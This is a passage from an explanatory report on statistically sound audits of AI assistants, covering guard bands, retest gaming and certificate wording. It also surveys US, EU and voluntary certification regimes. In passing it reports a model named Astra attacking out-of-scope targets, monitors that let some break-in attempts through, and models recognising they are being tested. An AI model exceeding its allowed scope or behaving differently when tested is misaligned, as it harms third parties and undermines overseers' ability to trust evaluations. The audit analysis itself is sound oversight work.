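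The calculation also treats the judges as independent draws from the judges she would accept, but models from one company may share habits. Anand found that open judge models from different families disagreed about twice as much as those from the same family, so three models from one family may count as fewer than three independent judges.

The margin also excludes errors that all the judges share. If all three miss one failure in ten and never flag a good answer by mistake, correcting for this raises the 4.6% bound to 5.1%, which is a fail. Marsh therefore has to check the judges against human labels and correct the rate first, and the correction adds some uncertainty.

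She also assumes that the prompts are independent, which they might not be if 40 of them came from the same customer. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of such dependence between questions on a public leaderboard covering more than 4,000 models. The formula leaves out interactions between judges and prompts, which were substantial in Messing's safety data.

The factor 1.645 comes from the normal distribution, which is a reasonable approximation with around 30 failures but a bad one with two or three. The variance of a failure rate also grows as the rate approaches 50%, so a careful auditor would recalculate the variance at the 5% limit. In this example, doing so changes none of the four verdicts.

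A technical fault can make a component of the uncertainty look smaller than it is. In Anand's study, a server returned stored copies of the judges' earlier replies for 99.8% of the repeated requests. The judges would have seemed perfectly consistent if he hadn't noticed that the replies had the same identifiers.

### Who pays for a wrong verdict

Marsh can make two mistakes. If she passes an assistant whose true failure rate is above 5%, customers may buy policies that don't cover them. If she fails one whose rate is below 5%, the insurer loses the money it spent on the assistant, and customers lose a service that might have helped them.

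In metrology, the science of measurement, the chance of a wrong pass is called the consumer's risk and the chance of a wrong fail the producer's risk. Each is named after the party that the error often harms. These terms appear in a 2012 guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) and seven partner organisations.

The simplest rule is to pass any assistant whose measured rate is below the tolerance. This rule is unreliable for rates near the tolerance. If the tolerance is 5% and an assistant's measured rate is 4.99%, its true rate is about as likely to be above 5% as below it.

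Laboratories that want more protection for the consumer use a guard band, a safety margin between the tolerance and the highest measurement that still passes. With three judges, Marsh's guard band is 1.645 × 0.96, or about 1.6 percentage points, so the assistant's measured result must be below 3.4%. With one judge, it must be below 2.7%. This is the same rule as comparing the upper bound with 5%, but the insurer can see in advance what result it needs.

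*Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from ILAC, the global association for laboratory accreditation, lists the risks of several guard bands. It gives the width of each band in units of *U*, which is about two standard errors.

| Guard band | Chance of a wrong pass |
|---|---|
| None | up to 50% |
| 0.83 *U* | under 5% |
| 1 *U* | under 2.5% |
| 1.5 *U* | under 0.16% |

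A wider guard band always raises the producer's risk. If the insurer's assistant had a true failure rate of exactly 3%, it would still fail the audit under Marsh's rule about 57% of the time with one judge and 33% with three. Better measurement reduces this risk without increasing the risk to customers, so a company with a good product should want to pay for the extra judges.

The guard band can also go on the other side of the limit. OIML's guide gives the example of police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding. If their radar has a standard error of 2% of the measured speed, they should issue tickets in a 100 km/h zone only for readings of about 107 km/h or more. A regulator who wants to order a chatbot off the market may need the same kind of evidence. With Marsh's three judges and a 5% risk, the regulator would wait for a measured failure rate above 6.6%.

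ILAC's guidelines assume that whoever receives the laboratory's statement chooses the rule and accepts the risk. This works when a factory sends its own gauges for testing. In an AI audit, a wrong pass often harms others rather than the company that receives the certificate, so the company has a reason to prefer a narrow guard band. OIML's guide treats the limits as business or policy decisions, and statistics can't determine who should make them.

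### An inconclusive verdict

After her audit with one judge, Marsh doesn't know whether the assistant meets the limit, but under a pass/fail rule the result is a fail. The measured 3% is too high to show that it does, and far too low to show that it doesn't.

With guard bands on both sides of the tolerance, she can give one of three verdicts. With one judge, a measured rate below 2.7% is a pass, one above 7.3% is a fail, and anything in between is inconclusive. With three judges, the inconclusive range shrinks to 3.4–6.6%.

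ILAC's guidelines split the middle range into a "conditional pass" below the tolerance and a "conditional fail" above it. ILAC puts the chance of a wrong decision in that range at up to 50%. Conditional results seem unwise for a public certificate, because a company could easily drop the word "conditional" from its advertising.

BSI's *Statistical methods guidelines for the evaluation of conformity with specified requirements* explicitly give no rules for acting on an inconclusive result, so the audit contract needs to set them. If the product is not yet on sale, the insurer can keep it off the website until there is better evidence. If customers already use the assistant, leaving it running after an inconclusive audit has the same effect as a pass. The contract should state whether the assistant stays online, who pays for further tests and when they must finish.

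### Fixing the rule and counting the attempts

The worked audit could pass or fail depending on how many judges Marsh used and whether she counted their error. If she made those choices after seeing the results, she could justify either verdict. For this reason, ILAC expects the laboratory and customer to agree on the decision rule before anyone takes a measurement.

The rule for an AI audit has to cover more than the guard band. Marsh and the insurer should agree on how many prompts, runs and judges to use, how to treat refusals, which sources of error to include in the margin and when to stop testing. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, similarly recommends that evaluators set their objectives before testing and document every change in procedure and its effect on the results. It covers automated tests of ability but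 not how to interpret the results, so an auditor can't take a pass/fail rule from it.

The easiest way to get around a good rule is to repeat the audit until the assistant passes. Suppose an assistant's true failure rate is exactly 5%, and each audit has a 5% chance of passing it by luck. With five independent attempts, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%. With 14 attempts, it is 51%. A customer who sees only the final certificate can't tell how many audits came before it.

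Developers have made repeated attempts at public rankings. Messing cites research by Singh and colleagues, which found that Meta tested 27 private versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before launch and published only the best result. He estimated that picking the best of 27 could gain an entrant 56 points by luck on Elo, a rating scale from chess, when one judge model with one set of instructions did the scoring. Averaging three judges and five sets of instructions cut the gain to 32 points. A panel of judges therefore reduces the gain from repeated attempts, but detecting them requires a record of every attempt.

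An auditor can allow a limited number of retests by making each attempt stricter. If the insurer may try twice, Marsh splits the 5% risk into 2.5% for each attempt. She then adds 1.96 standard errors instead of 1.645, which raises the upper bound with three judges from 4.6% to 4.9%, and the model still passes. With five attempts at 1% each, the bound is 5.2% and the same result fails. The same method works if she plans from the start to add judges after an inconclusive first round.

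A company that has repaired its assistant should be able to have it retested. Marsh needs fresh prompts for that audit, because the developers may have corrected only the answers she reported. She should also list the earlier attempts, or the insurer could change one sentence of the instructions each time and call each attempt the first.

### What the certificate must print

ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, already sets a minimum. As ILAC's guidelines explain, a laboratory that states a product conforms must identify the results behind the statement, the requirements the product met or failed, and the decision rule, unless the requirement already includes that rule. An inconsistent language model needs a longer statement. For the insurer, it might read:

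> This audit, the first of the assistant in any version, tested the claim that fewer than 5% of its answers to customers' first questions misstate what a policy covers. The insurer set that limit. The audit covered the public website as a customer reached it from 2 to 6 November 2026, and the attached record lists the model version, instructions, tools, settings and safety filter. The test used 500 questions drawn at random from those customers asked in September 2026, each run twice. Three named judge models scored all 1,000 answers using the attached rubric. The average failure rate was 3.0%, and the judges' separate rates were 1.8%, 3.0% and 4.2%. The assistant declined to answer 6% of the questions, and these count as passes. A human check of the judges' labels, also attached, found no consistent error in either direction. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 4.6%, which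 includes variation between questions, runs and judges. Under the rule agreed on 20 October 2026, the assistant passes if the upper bound is below 5% and fails if the lower bound is above 5%, and any other result is inconclusive. The assistant therefore passes. The verdict does not cover follow-up questions, languages other than English or users who try to provoke errors. It expires on 31 January 2027, or earlier if any part of the system changes. The responsible auditor is Marsh, who was paid by the insurer.

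Listing each judge's rate takes one line and lets a reader who trusts only the strictest judge see that judge's rate, 4.2%. Readers also need the number of earlier audits to interpret the 95%.

A website badge has no room for most of this. If the insurer uses one, the badge should at least link to the full statement and show the claim, the 4.6% upper bound and the expiry date beside the word "pass".

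## Who has the authority to certify a model

Marsh's certificate for the insurer names her as the responsible auditor but mentions no licence. She doesn't need one as of late 2026, because anyone in the United States can test a chat assistant and publish a verdict on it. How much the verdict matters depends on the law, contract or professional scheme behind it.

### Developers, evaluators and government institutes

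Most published claims about a leading model's safety come from its developer. They usually appear in a system card, a document released with the model that describes its abilities, risks and the tests the developer ran. Because the developer chooses the tests, the number of runs and the result it will accept, a system card reports an evaluation rather than an audit.

New state laws are giving system cards some legal force. One is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which covers "frontier models", defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The act puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. When such a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment, which it may include in a system card. Catastrophic risk here means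 a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The state can seek a fine for a materially false or misleading statement about that risk, unless the developer made it in good faith and had reasonable grounds.

A true statement in a system card can still be weak evidence. If the card reports no harmful answers to 100 different questions, each asked once, the true failure rate could be almost 3%. The developer probably wouldn't break the law by failing to mention that the rate could be this high.

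Developers also invite outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research to test their models. These groups have expertise but no legal authority. The developer decides who gets access and for how long. SecureBio, for example, was given four days with GPT-6 Astra. Evaluators may also report findings without reaching a verdict, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer can release its model regardless of what the evaluator finds, unless a contract prevents it.

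Two government institutes, the UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, test leading models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. AISI has stated that it does not aim to designate any system as safe. Neither institute can block a release, even if a test reveals behaviour like Astra's attacks on out-of-scope targets, which AISI caught.

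President Trump signed an order on advanced AI on 2 June 2026, which EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) summarises. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the order set up a voluntary regime under which the government can examine frontier models before their public release.

### Accredited certificates for management systems

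A company can already get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. It covers AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI. To meet the standard, the organisation has to assess the risks of its AI, decide how to deal with them, monitor the results and correct problems.

The company chooses and pays a certification body, whose auditors read documents, interview staff and inspect records. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, can check that the certification body is competent and impartial. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, including what their auditors need to know. A certification body can sell certificates without being accredited, so a buyer should check who, if anyone, accredited the body that issued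 the certificate.

The pharmacy chain could hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate while its assistant recommends too much paracetamol in 7% of answers. The certificate would show that the chain has a procedure for finding and correcting such errors. An auditor might notice that the chain never acted on its own error reports, but the standard doesn't set a maximum failure rate, of 2% or any other figure, for her to check the assistant against.

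ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, requires audit reports to warn that the auditors relied on a sample of the available information. That sample consists of records and interviews, not the model's answers. The standard also requires an appeals procedure run by people who took no part in the audit or the decision. A company that loses its certificate can usually still sell the product legally, though its customers' contracts may require certification.

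### Illinois: an annual audit of the developer

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. From 1 January 2028, each large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the act's rules on safety frameworks.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor doesn't need a state licence but must demonstrate competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety.

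A safety framework is the developer's own plan for managing catastrophic risk. The act lists ten subjects the framework must address, such as cybersecurity and the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, but the developer sets those thresholds. The auditor then reports whether the developer "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls.

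Suppose a developer commits in its framework to asking the model 100 questions about making weapons before each release, once each at temperature zero. The auditor checks the logs and finds that the developer did this. She can report compliance without asking the model any questions herself, even though the test would miss many failures that occur at the temperature customers get. She has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for her audit, so she might be able to test the model, but no clause requires her to.

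Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the state's Attorney General and emergency management agency. The developer may remove trade secrets and material that could endanger public safety, and it may require the auditor to read sensitive files on its premises without taking notes. An outside expert may therefore be unable to repeat the audit from the published report.

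A bad report may help the Attorney General sue, because failing to follow the framework violates the act, but it doesn't take the model off the market. A court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a developer just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the Attorney General can bring such a case, so an injured customer would have to sue under another law.

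The act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and the report must describe the auditor's method. The audit section sets no sample size or margin of error. Accounting has a long tradition that gives such a phrase meaning, but there is much less agreement on how many times an auditor should ask a model a dangerous question.

### California: rules for the auditors

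In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. SB 813 creates a designation for expert auditors, and AB 1405 creates a register.

SB 813 originally dealt with occupational therapists' client records, but legislators replaced that text with a plan to certify AI models. They then moved away from that plan in later drafts, summaries of which are reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Under the first draft about AI, private organisations would have certified models and withdrawn certification from those that fell short. A company sued for injury or property damage could have used the certificate as a defence. Under the next draft, the certificate would only have created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the person suing could try to disprove.

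A later version of the bill dropped the legal protection and concentrated on standards. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a state commission would have written minimum standards for complying with the law and advanced standards for systems that substantially exceeded the minimum. Under that version, an audit would have assessed whether a model met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security.

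The final text defines an audit as an assessment of "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. The legislature thus changed what is audited from the model's behaviour to the company's procedures.

By January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating an auditor as an "independent verification organization". Applicants must submit their proposed benchmarks, metrics and methods. They may charge the companies they assess reasonable market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

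Senator McNerney's office describes the law he wrote as a voluntary framework for independent assessments of AI systems and models. That sounds broader than the law's definition of an audit, but it is partly justified because a designated organisation must have expertise in assessing the risks of a system or model. The agency could still favour applicants who are good at testing behaviour. Its criteria will affect this more than the statute will, and it has another year to write them.

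AB 1405 makes registration compulsory for anyone who sells or conducts these compliance audits from January 2029. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out the conditions:

- An auditor can't assess a system or control that she materially designed, built or operated for the client.
- She can't take part in an audit if, in the previous 12 months, she worked for the client in a role with material responsibility for its subject.
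- She can't seek or accept a job with the client during the audit. An earlier draft also banned this for 12 months afterwards, but the legislature removed that restriction.
- Her report must list the limits of the audit, including any material gaps in her evidence or access.

Licensed accountants can meet the independence and reporting rules by following their own profession's standards, so they don't have to follow a second set of similar rules. But an accounting licence doesn't show that someone can measure a language model's failure rate.

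The law sets no minimum detection rate. The registration form comes closest to addressing error, because it requires auditors to describe the basis for any claim they make about the accuracy, reliability or validity of their methods. If Ortega states that he found 32 of 40 planted faults, for example, he must describe the basis for that claim, though he can leave out trade secrets. If he makes no such claim, he doesn't have to justify anything.

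If an auditor violates the law, the agency can remove her from the register and refer her to the Attorney General, after giving her a chance to correct or contest the violation. The law gives no similar procedure to a company that thinks its auditor reached the wrong verdict. California also publishes a statement that registration is not an endorsement, so Marsh could not honestly advertise herself as approved by the state.

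### New York and Virginia

New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and transparency reports, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The act's amended text shares definitions, thresholds and structure with the Illinois act and with SB 53, an earlier California law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that neither New York's act nor SB 53 requires an annual third-party audit.

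In New York, the developer describes both its plan and how well it followed it, and officials have no auditor's report to read unless the developer commissions one for another reason. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) rightly calls the independent verification in Illinois a significant addition to this approach, although the developer still writes the plan that the auditor verifies.

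Through HB 797, Virginia has only ordered a study, in which a legislative commission is to recommend a law on licensing AI auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, which advised on the Illinois bill and testified on the California ones, expects Virginia's legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

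### The European Union

The European Commission has more power over developers than any of these states. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include the large language models behind chat assistants. Its AI Office can evaluate a model to judge compliance when the developer's documents are not enough, or to investigate a possible Europe-wide risk.

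The Commission can do the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts, so the developer doesn't choose the examiner. The Commission can also demand access to the model through an API or to its source code. The evaluation can cover the model's behaviour as well as the company's compliance.

If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to reduce it. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. The Commission doesn't issue a certificate for a good result. It may take no action, but that doesn't mean it has found the model safe.

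The act's article on these evaluations doesn't specify how many runs are needed or how much error is acceptable. A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models gives more guidance, listing large enough samples, measures of statistical significance and repeated runs as examples of what makes an evaluation rigorous. Developers that sign the code still have to decide how large a sample they need.

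A notified body is an organisation that an EU country has designated to check certain products before they go on sale. Under the AI Act, notified bodies will assess some high-risk systems, such as certain biometric systems and AI in medical devices that already need an outside check. For most other high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system. These duties start to apply after 2026.

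For a biometric system, the notified body examines the provider's quality management and technical documents. If it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. A refusal to certify keeps the system off the market, so this is one of the few cases where a failed behavioural test can have direct legal consequences before anyone is harmed. The provider can appeal the refusal.

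The act also partly addresses inconsistent answers. High-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, and providers must declare their accuracy in the instructions for use. But the act sets no numerical threshold for "appropriate", so under the same article one body might accept a system that gives the same result in 95% of repeated runs while another requires 99%.

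### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The companies promise to put internal controls on their models, have an internal team check those controls, use an outside auditor or evaluator, and send the reports to an independent board committee.

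The outside assessor checks whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The answer depends on what the company intended. If it designed a monitor to catch 90% of attempts to break into other systems and the monitor does so, an assessor could report that it works as intended, even though one attempt in ten gets through.

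Under the accord described in Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company appoints its own assessor. The accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies will meet to develop standards and best practices. If an assessor finds a fault, the board committee must ensure the company repairs it, but the accord gives no outside body the power to check that it has.

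Desai criticises the accord for not defining who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Her assessment firm, Schellman, would probably gain from stricter qualifications, but the quoted commitments support her criticism about independence, since they use the word "independent" without giving any criteria for it.

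The accord allows that governments may later turn its steps into law. Illinois lets developers follow a designated federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own act if the federal document requires independent audits that are at least as strict. The accord probably wouldn't qualify, because it requires nothing. Trump has also created a "Super Intelligence Force", whose report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due around the start of February 2027.

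### Who can issue which statement

In the table, "appeal" means a way for the assessed company to challenge the result, unless the entry names someone else.

| Body | Source of authority | What it examines | Consequence | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, in a system card | Its own choice, or state disclosure laws | Its own model | Possible fine for false or missing statements | Courts, against a fine |
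| Evaluator such as METR or Apollo Research | Agreement with the developer | Mainly behaviour | None in law | Only if agreed |
| UK AISI or US CAISI | Government mandate and voluntary agreements | Mainly behaviour | None in law | No formal route |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification body | Contract, usually with accreditation | Management system | Company gains or loses a certificate | Certification body's appeals procedure |
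| Illinois auditor, from 2028 | SB 315 and the developer's contract | Compliance with the act, including the developer's own framework | Published report and possible lawsuit by the state | None against the report; courts, against a fine |
| California registered auditor, from 2029 | AB 1405 and a contract | Internal controls | Report to the client | Auditor can contest removal from the register |
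| California verification organisation, once designated | SB 813 | Internal controls, with expertise in model risks | Audit can serve as evidence in court | Agency has yet to write the suspension procedure |
| European Commission | EU AI Act | General-purpose models and their developers | Restriction, withdrawal or fine | EU courts |
| EU notified body | Designation by an EU country | Quality management, documents and sometimes behaviour | System may or may not go on sale | Appeal against the body's decision |
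| Assessor under the White House accord | Voluntary pledge and a contract | Controls and monitoring | Report to a board committee | None in the accord |

New York has no auditor to list. Its system belongs in the developer's row.

### Certifying a process or certifying behaviour

Most instruments in the table examine a document or a company's procedures. The evaluators and institutes that regularly measure behaviour have no power to act on what they find. The European bodies can test behaviour and act on the results, but the Commission doesn't issue certificates and the notified bodies cover only some systems. No US instrument in the table leads to a government certificate that a model's failure rate is below a specified level.

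This is probably partly because measurement is difficult. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know remain very hard to build. A legislator can require a company to publish a plan, and a court can establish whether it did, but a clause requiring a failure rate below 1% would need a population of requests, a scoring rule and all the other decisions in Marsh's contract.

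Process audits also have advantages when a model is inconsistent. The auditor can check whether a company retests after every update, reads complaints and quickly withdraws faulty versions, all of which can reduce harm from failures that tests missed. The auditor's conclusions may also remain useful after the company releases a new model, whereas a measured failure rate may no longer apply.

However, a company can follow all its procedures and still release a model that often fails. Suppose two pharmacy chains each promise to review 200 answers a month and withdraw an assistant that gives more than 20 dangerous doses. Both keep the promise, so both pass a process audit, but one assistant has a failure rate of 0.5% and the other 8%. Parents choosing between them could not learn from the certificates which one fails less often.

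A process audit can narrow this gap if the promised procedure includes a sound behavioural test. In its framework, the developer could commit to a number of items and runs, a check of the judges and an upper bound below 2%. A compliance auditor would then have to verify that the developer kept these commitments, and her finding would give some evidence about the model's behaviour. Illinois allows but doesn't require such a framework. AIUC-1, the private standard for AI agents, already combines a review of controls with tests of behaviour, though it is not a government licence.

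Regulators could also borrow from laboratory accreditation. ISO/IEC 17025, whose rules for reporting conformity appeared in the insurer's certificate, requires laboratories to evaluate the uncertainty of their measurements. An accreditation body could check how Marsh samples, validates her judge and calculates error before she issues a verdict. Accreditation would give buyers more reason to trust the failure rate she reports, but it would not settle whether 2% is acceptable.

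### When two qualified auditors disagree

Suppose one auditor reports that a developer in Illinois substantially complied with the act and another reports that it did not. The act doesn't specify whose report prevails or provide for a third auditor. Its audit section doesn't forbid a developer from replacing an auditor who seems likely to criticise it. If the Attorney General sued, a court would have to decide what the law required and whether the developer had done it.

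A California court could consider both reports, because an audit there is relevant evidence but not conclusive. The state's disciplinary procedure would help only if one auditor had broken the rules. If two honest, competent auditors got different results by chance, removing either from the register would not show which result was closer to the truth.

A company can appeal an ISO certification decision to the certification body, and can also complain to the body that accredits it. These procedures can reveal that the certification body ignored evidence or used an unqualified auditor. They do not combine two measurements of a model's failure rate, because the certificate covers a management system and the standard doesn't require the failure rate to be measured.

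The EU partly prevents notified bodies from reaching conflicting decisions about the same system. A provider applying for assessment of a biometric system must declare that it has not lodged the same application with another body. Notified bodies must also tell each other about certificates they refuse or withdraw, which makes it harder for a provider to keep applying until one approves. National authorities can act against a dangerous system even if it is certified, and the Commission can resolve some disputes between countries. The EU has therefore settled, in some cases, which public authority makes the final decision, but it has not specified how that authority should weigh a failure rate of 1% from one team against 7% from another.

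Testing laboratories deal with this by measuring the same sample and comparing their results, as ISO/IEC 17025 calls for where suitable comparisons are available. A laboratory whose figure is far from the others has to look for the cause before a customer's verdict depends on its measurements. The government institutes' joint maths tests worked much the same way. The Illinois and California laws don't require AI auditors to take part in such comparisons.

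## Who should be trusted to decide

A comparison between laboratories can show that one auditor's figure is an outlier, but not whether an error rate they all agree on is low enough. Even if every auditor finds that 1.5% of the pharmacy assistant's answers recommend too much paracetamol, somebody still has to decide whether parents should use the assistant.

### Why a failure rate doesn't settle the tolerance

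Suppose 10,000 parents use the assistant each month. Before it existed, 3,000 of them guessed the dose and gave too much 5% of the time. The other 7,000 asked a pharmacist, who recommended too much 0.1% of the time.

| Parents | Excessive doses before | Excessive doses with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 who used to guess | 150 | 45 |
| 7,000 who used to ask a pharmacist | 7 | 105 |
| All 10,000 | 157 | 150 |

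The total falls slightly, but the risk for parents who used to ask a pharmacist is 15 times higher. Someone who cares only about the total would allow the assistant, while someone who thinks a new product shouldn't make any group much worse off would reject it. They can agree on every number in the table, so further testing wouldn't end their disagreement. The pharmacy chain saves its pharmacists' time if the assistant is allowed, so it has a reason to judge by the total.

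### How an interested party can influence the measurement

When a model is inconsistent, the auditor also has to make many decisions that have more than one defensible answer. She must decide which population of questions to draw from, who or what judges the answers, how to score refusals, how many hours to spend searching for failures, and how to treat runs in which the model shows signs of recognising a test.

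Suppose the assistant's failure rate is 3.2% under middling choices, and the more favourable option on each of these five points lowers it by a tenth. All five together lower it to 3.2% × 0.9^5, or 1.9%, which is under the chain's 2% limit. A competitor that made the opposite choices, each raising the rate by a tenth, could report 5.2% for the same assistant, and neither party would have to falsify anything.

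Agreeing on the rule before testing only partly solves the problem, because a developer that has already run its own tests may know which options favour its model. Whoever writes the test plan can therefore influence the verdict, even if somebody else runs the tests.

### Six possible decision-makers

The developer knows the model best and can repair it fastest. But it loses money when it delays a release, while other people bear much of the harm from a bad one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has acknowledged a related problem with his company's long safety reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

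A paid evaluator can find problems the developer missed, but it needs the developer's permission to test the next model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "can almost dictate terms". Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Such an evaluator can still measure a failure rate honestly, but it is a poor choice to decide what rate is acceptable, because it could lose future work by setting a strict limit.

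A licensed private verifier would have more authority than an ordinary evaluator, but it would still have clients. The dispute about such verifiers comes below.

A state body can demand access and doesn't rely on the developer for payment, but its rules can still miss the problem they were meant to address. New York City passed a law in 2021 that requires audits of AI hiring tools, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that the law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully. Scope matters as much as the quality of the audits. If a law covered only tools that make the final decision, for example, an employer could avoid an audit by having a recruiter approve each of the software's rejections. The applicants would be no better off, even if every audit that took place was accurate.

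Deployers and professional users know more about the consequences of an error. A pharmacist who reviews the assistant's answers and catches 90% of its mistakes would reduce a 2% error rate to 0.2% before any answer reached a parent. She might reasonably accept an error rate from the assistant that would be too high for an unsupervised website. But the chain that employs her saves money if she spends less time on each answer, and she may then catch fewer mistakes.

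Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, expects business customers and insurers to demand audits even if no law requires them, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Insurers pay claims when a system fails, so they have a good reason to want an accurate failure rate. That interest doesn't extend to harm that never leads to a claim, such as a child's unexplained stomach pain.

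The people affected have the strongest claim to a say in setting the tolerance, because they bear the harm. They often can't inspect the model, and they may disagree about what is acceptable. A panel of parents could still discuss the table of 10,000 parents without learning to calculate kappa, but they would need someone they trust to supply the numbers.

### The dispute over licensed verifiers

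Under one proposal, the government chooses the goal and private firms do the testing. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a version of this in 2023, called "regulatory markets". Andrew Freedman, who leads the AI governance nonprofit Fathom, has since argued for a similar system of independent verification organisations.

Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, summarises the design that Hadfield and Clark's proposal shares with Fathom's. The government sets safety standards in terms of outcomes and licenses the verifiers. Developers who opt in must get a certificate from a verifier and receive partial protection from lawsuits in return. A verifier that fails to secure the required outcomes can lose its licence. In Hadfield and Clark's version, a verifier could also impose meaningful penalties on a developer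 without dropping it as a client. Scholl points out that verifiers in Fathom's version lack this power.

Freedman thinks the arrangement could "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics. Verifiers would establish what a model does, and elected governments would decide what to permit. Competition might also reward verifiers for developing better tests.

Scholl replies that verifiers would compete to be fast and cheap. His main example is the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans into packages and paid the agencies to rate them. If an analyst thought a package didn't deserve the top rating, the bank could go to a more lenient agency. The US government had certified the agencies, yet their ratings did not match the risks.

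Scholl draws a more mixed comparison with accounting firms. Customers abandoned Arthur Andersen after the collapse of its client Enron, so a bad audit can destroy an auditor. But he says governments have since avoided putting large accounting firms out of business, because so few remain. The accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of only $745,000.

These cases show that a government licence doesn't remove the incentive to please a paying client, though not how often AI verifiers would give in to it. Under Freedman's proposal, a verifier could lose its licence over bad outcomes, a penalty the agencies largely escaped. But serious outcomes may be too rare to reveal a lax verifier in time.

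Suppose a careful verifier certifies ten models, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and a lax one certifies ten models with a 2% chance. After five years, the careful verifier has a 61% chance of a clean record, and the lax one still has a 36% chance. A government that waited for a disaster before withdrawing a verifier's licence would often leave the lax one licensed.

Scholl also doubts that anyone can protect the facts from politics, noting that vaccines have been drawn into political fights even though they are safe. This is a fair objection to the word "insulate", but it isn't a reason to merge the two jobs, because good measurements of vaccine safety are still useful to people who want to know whether a vaccine is safe.

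Anthropic has proposed a framework for legislation that would address the problem of developers choosing lenient auditors. Large developers would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and The Decoder reports that a rating and assignment system would prevent "evaluator shopping". Scholl had already considered random assignment, which reformers discussed for the credit-rating agencies. He argues that it would destroy the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve.

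Instead of assigning verifiers purely at random, a public body could plant faults in test models, as Hale did for Marsh and Ortega, and give more work to verifiers that find more of them with few false alarms. Verifiers would then compete on accuracy rather than on pleasing developers. The main weakness is that they might learn to find planted faults without getting better at finding real ones.

### Who pays the evaluator

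In September 2026, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on evaluators who work inside AI companies. The letter's minimum conditions, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, are that an AI company shouldn't own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that no payment should depend on the findings.

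Anthropic's partnership with Accenture, announced the same day, seems hard to reconcile with the condition about other business. Accenture's AI firm, Faculty, leads the work, and Anthropic pays for it directly. NPR reports that Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. A damaging report could therefore hurt sales that benefit Faculty's parent company, though that doesn't show that Faculty will soften a finding.

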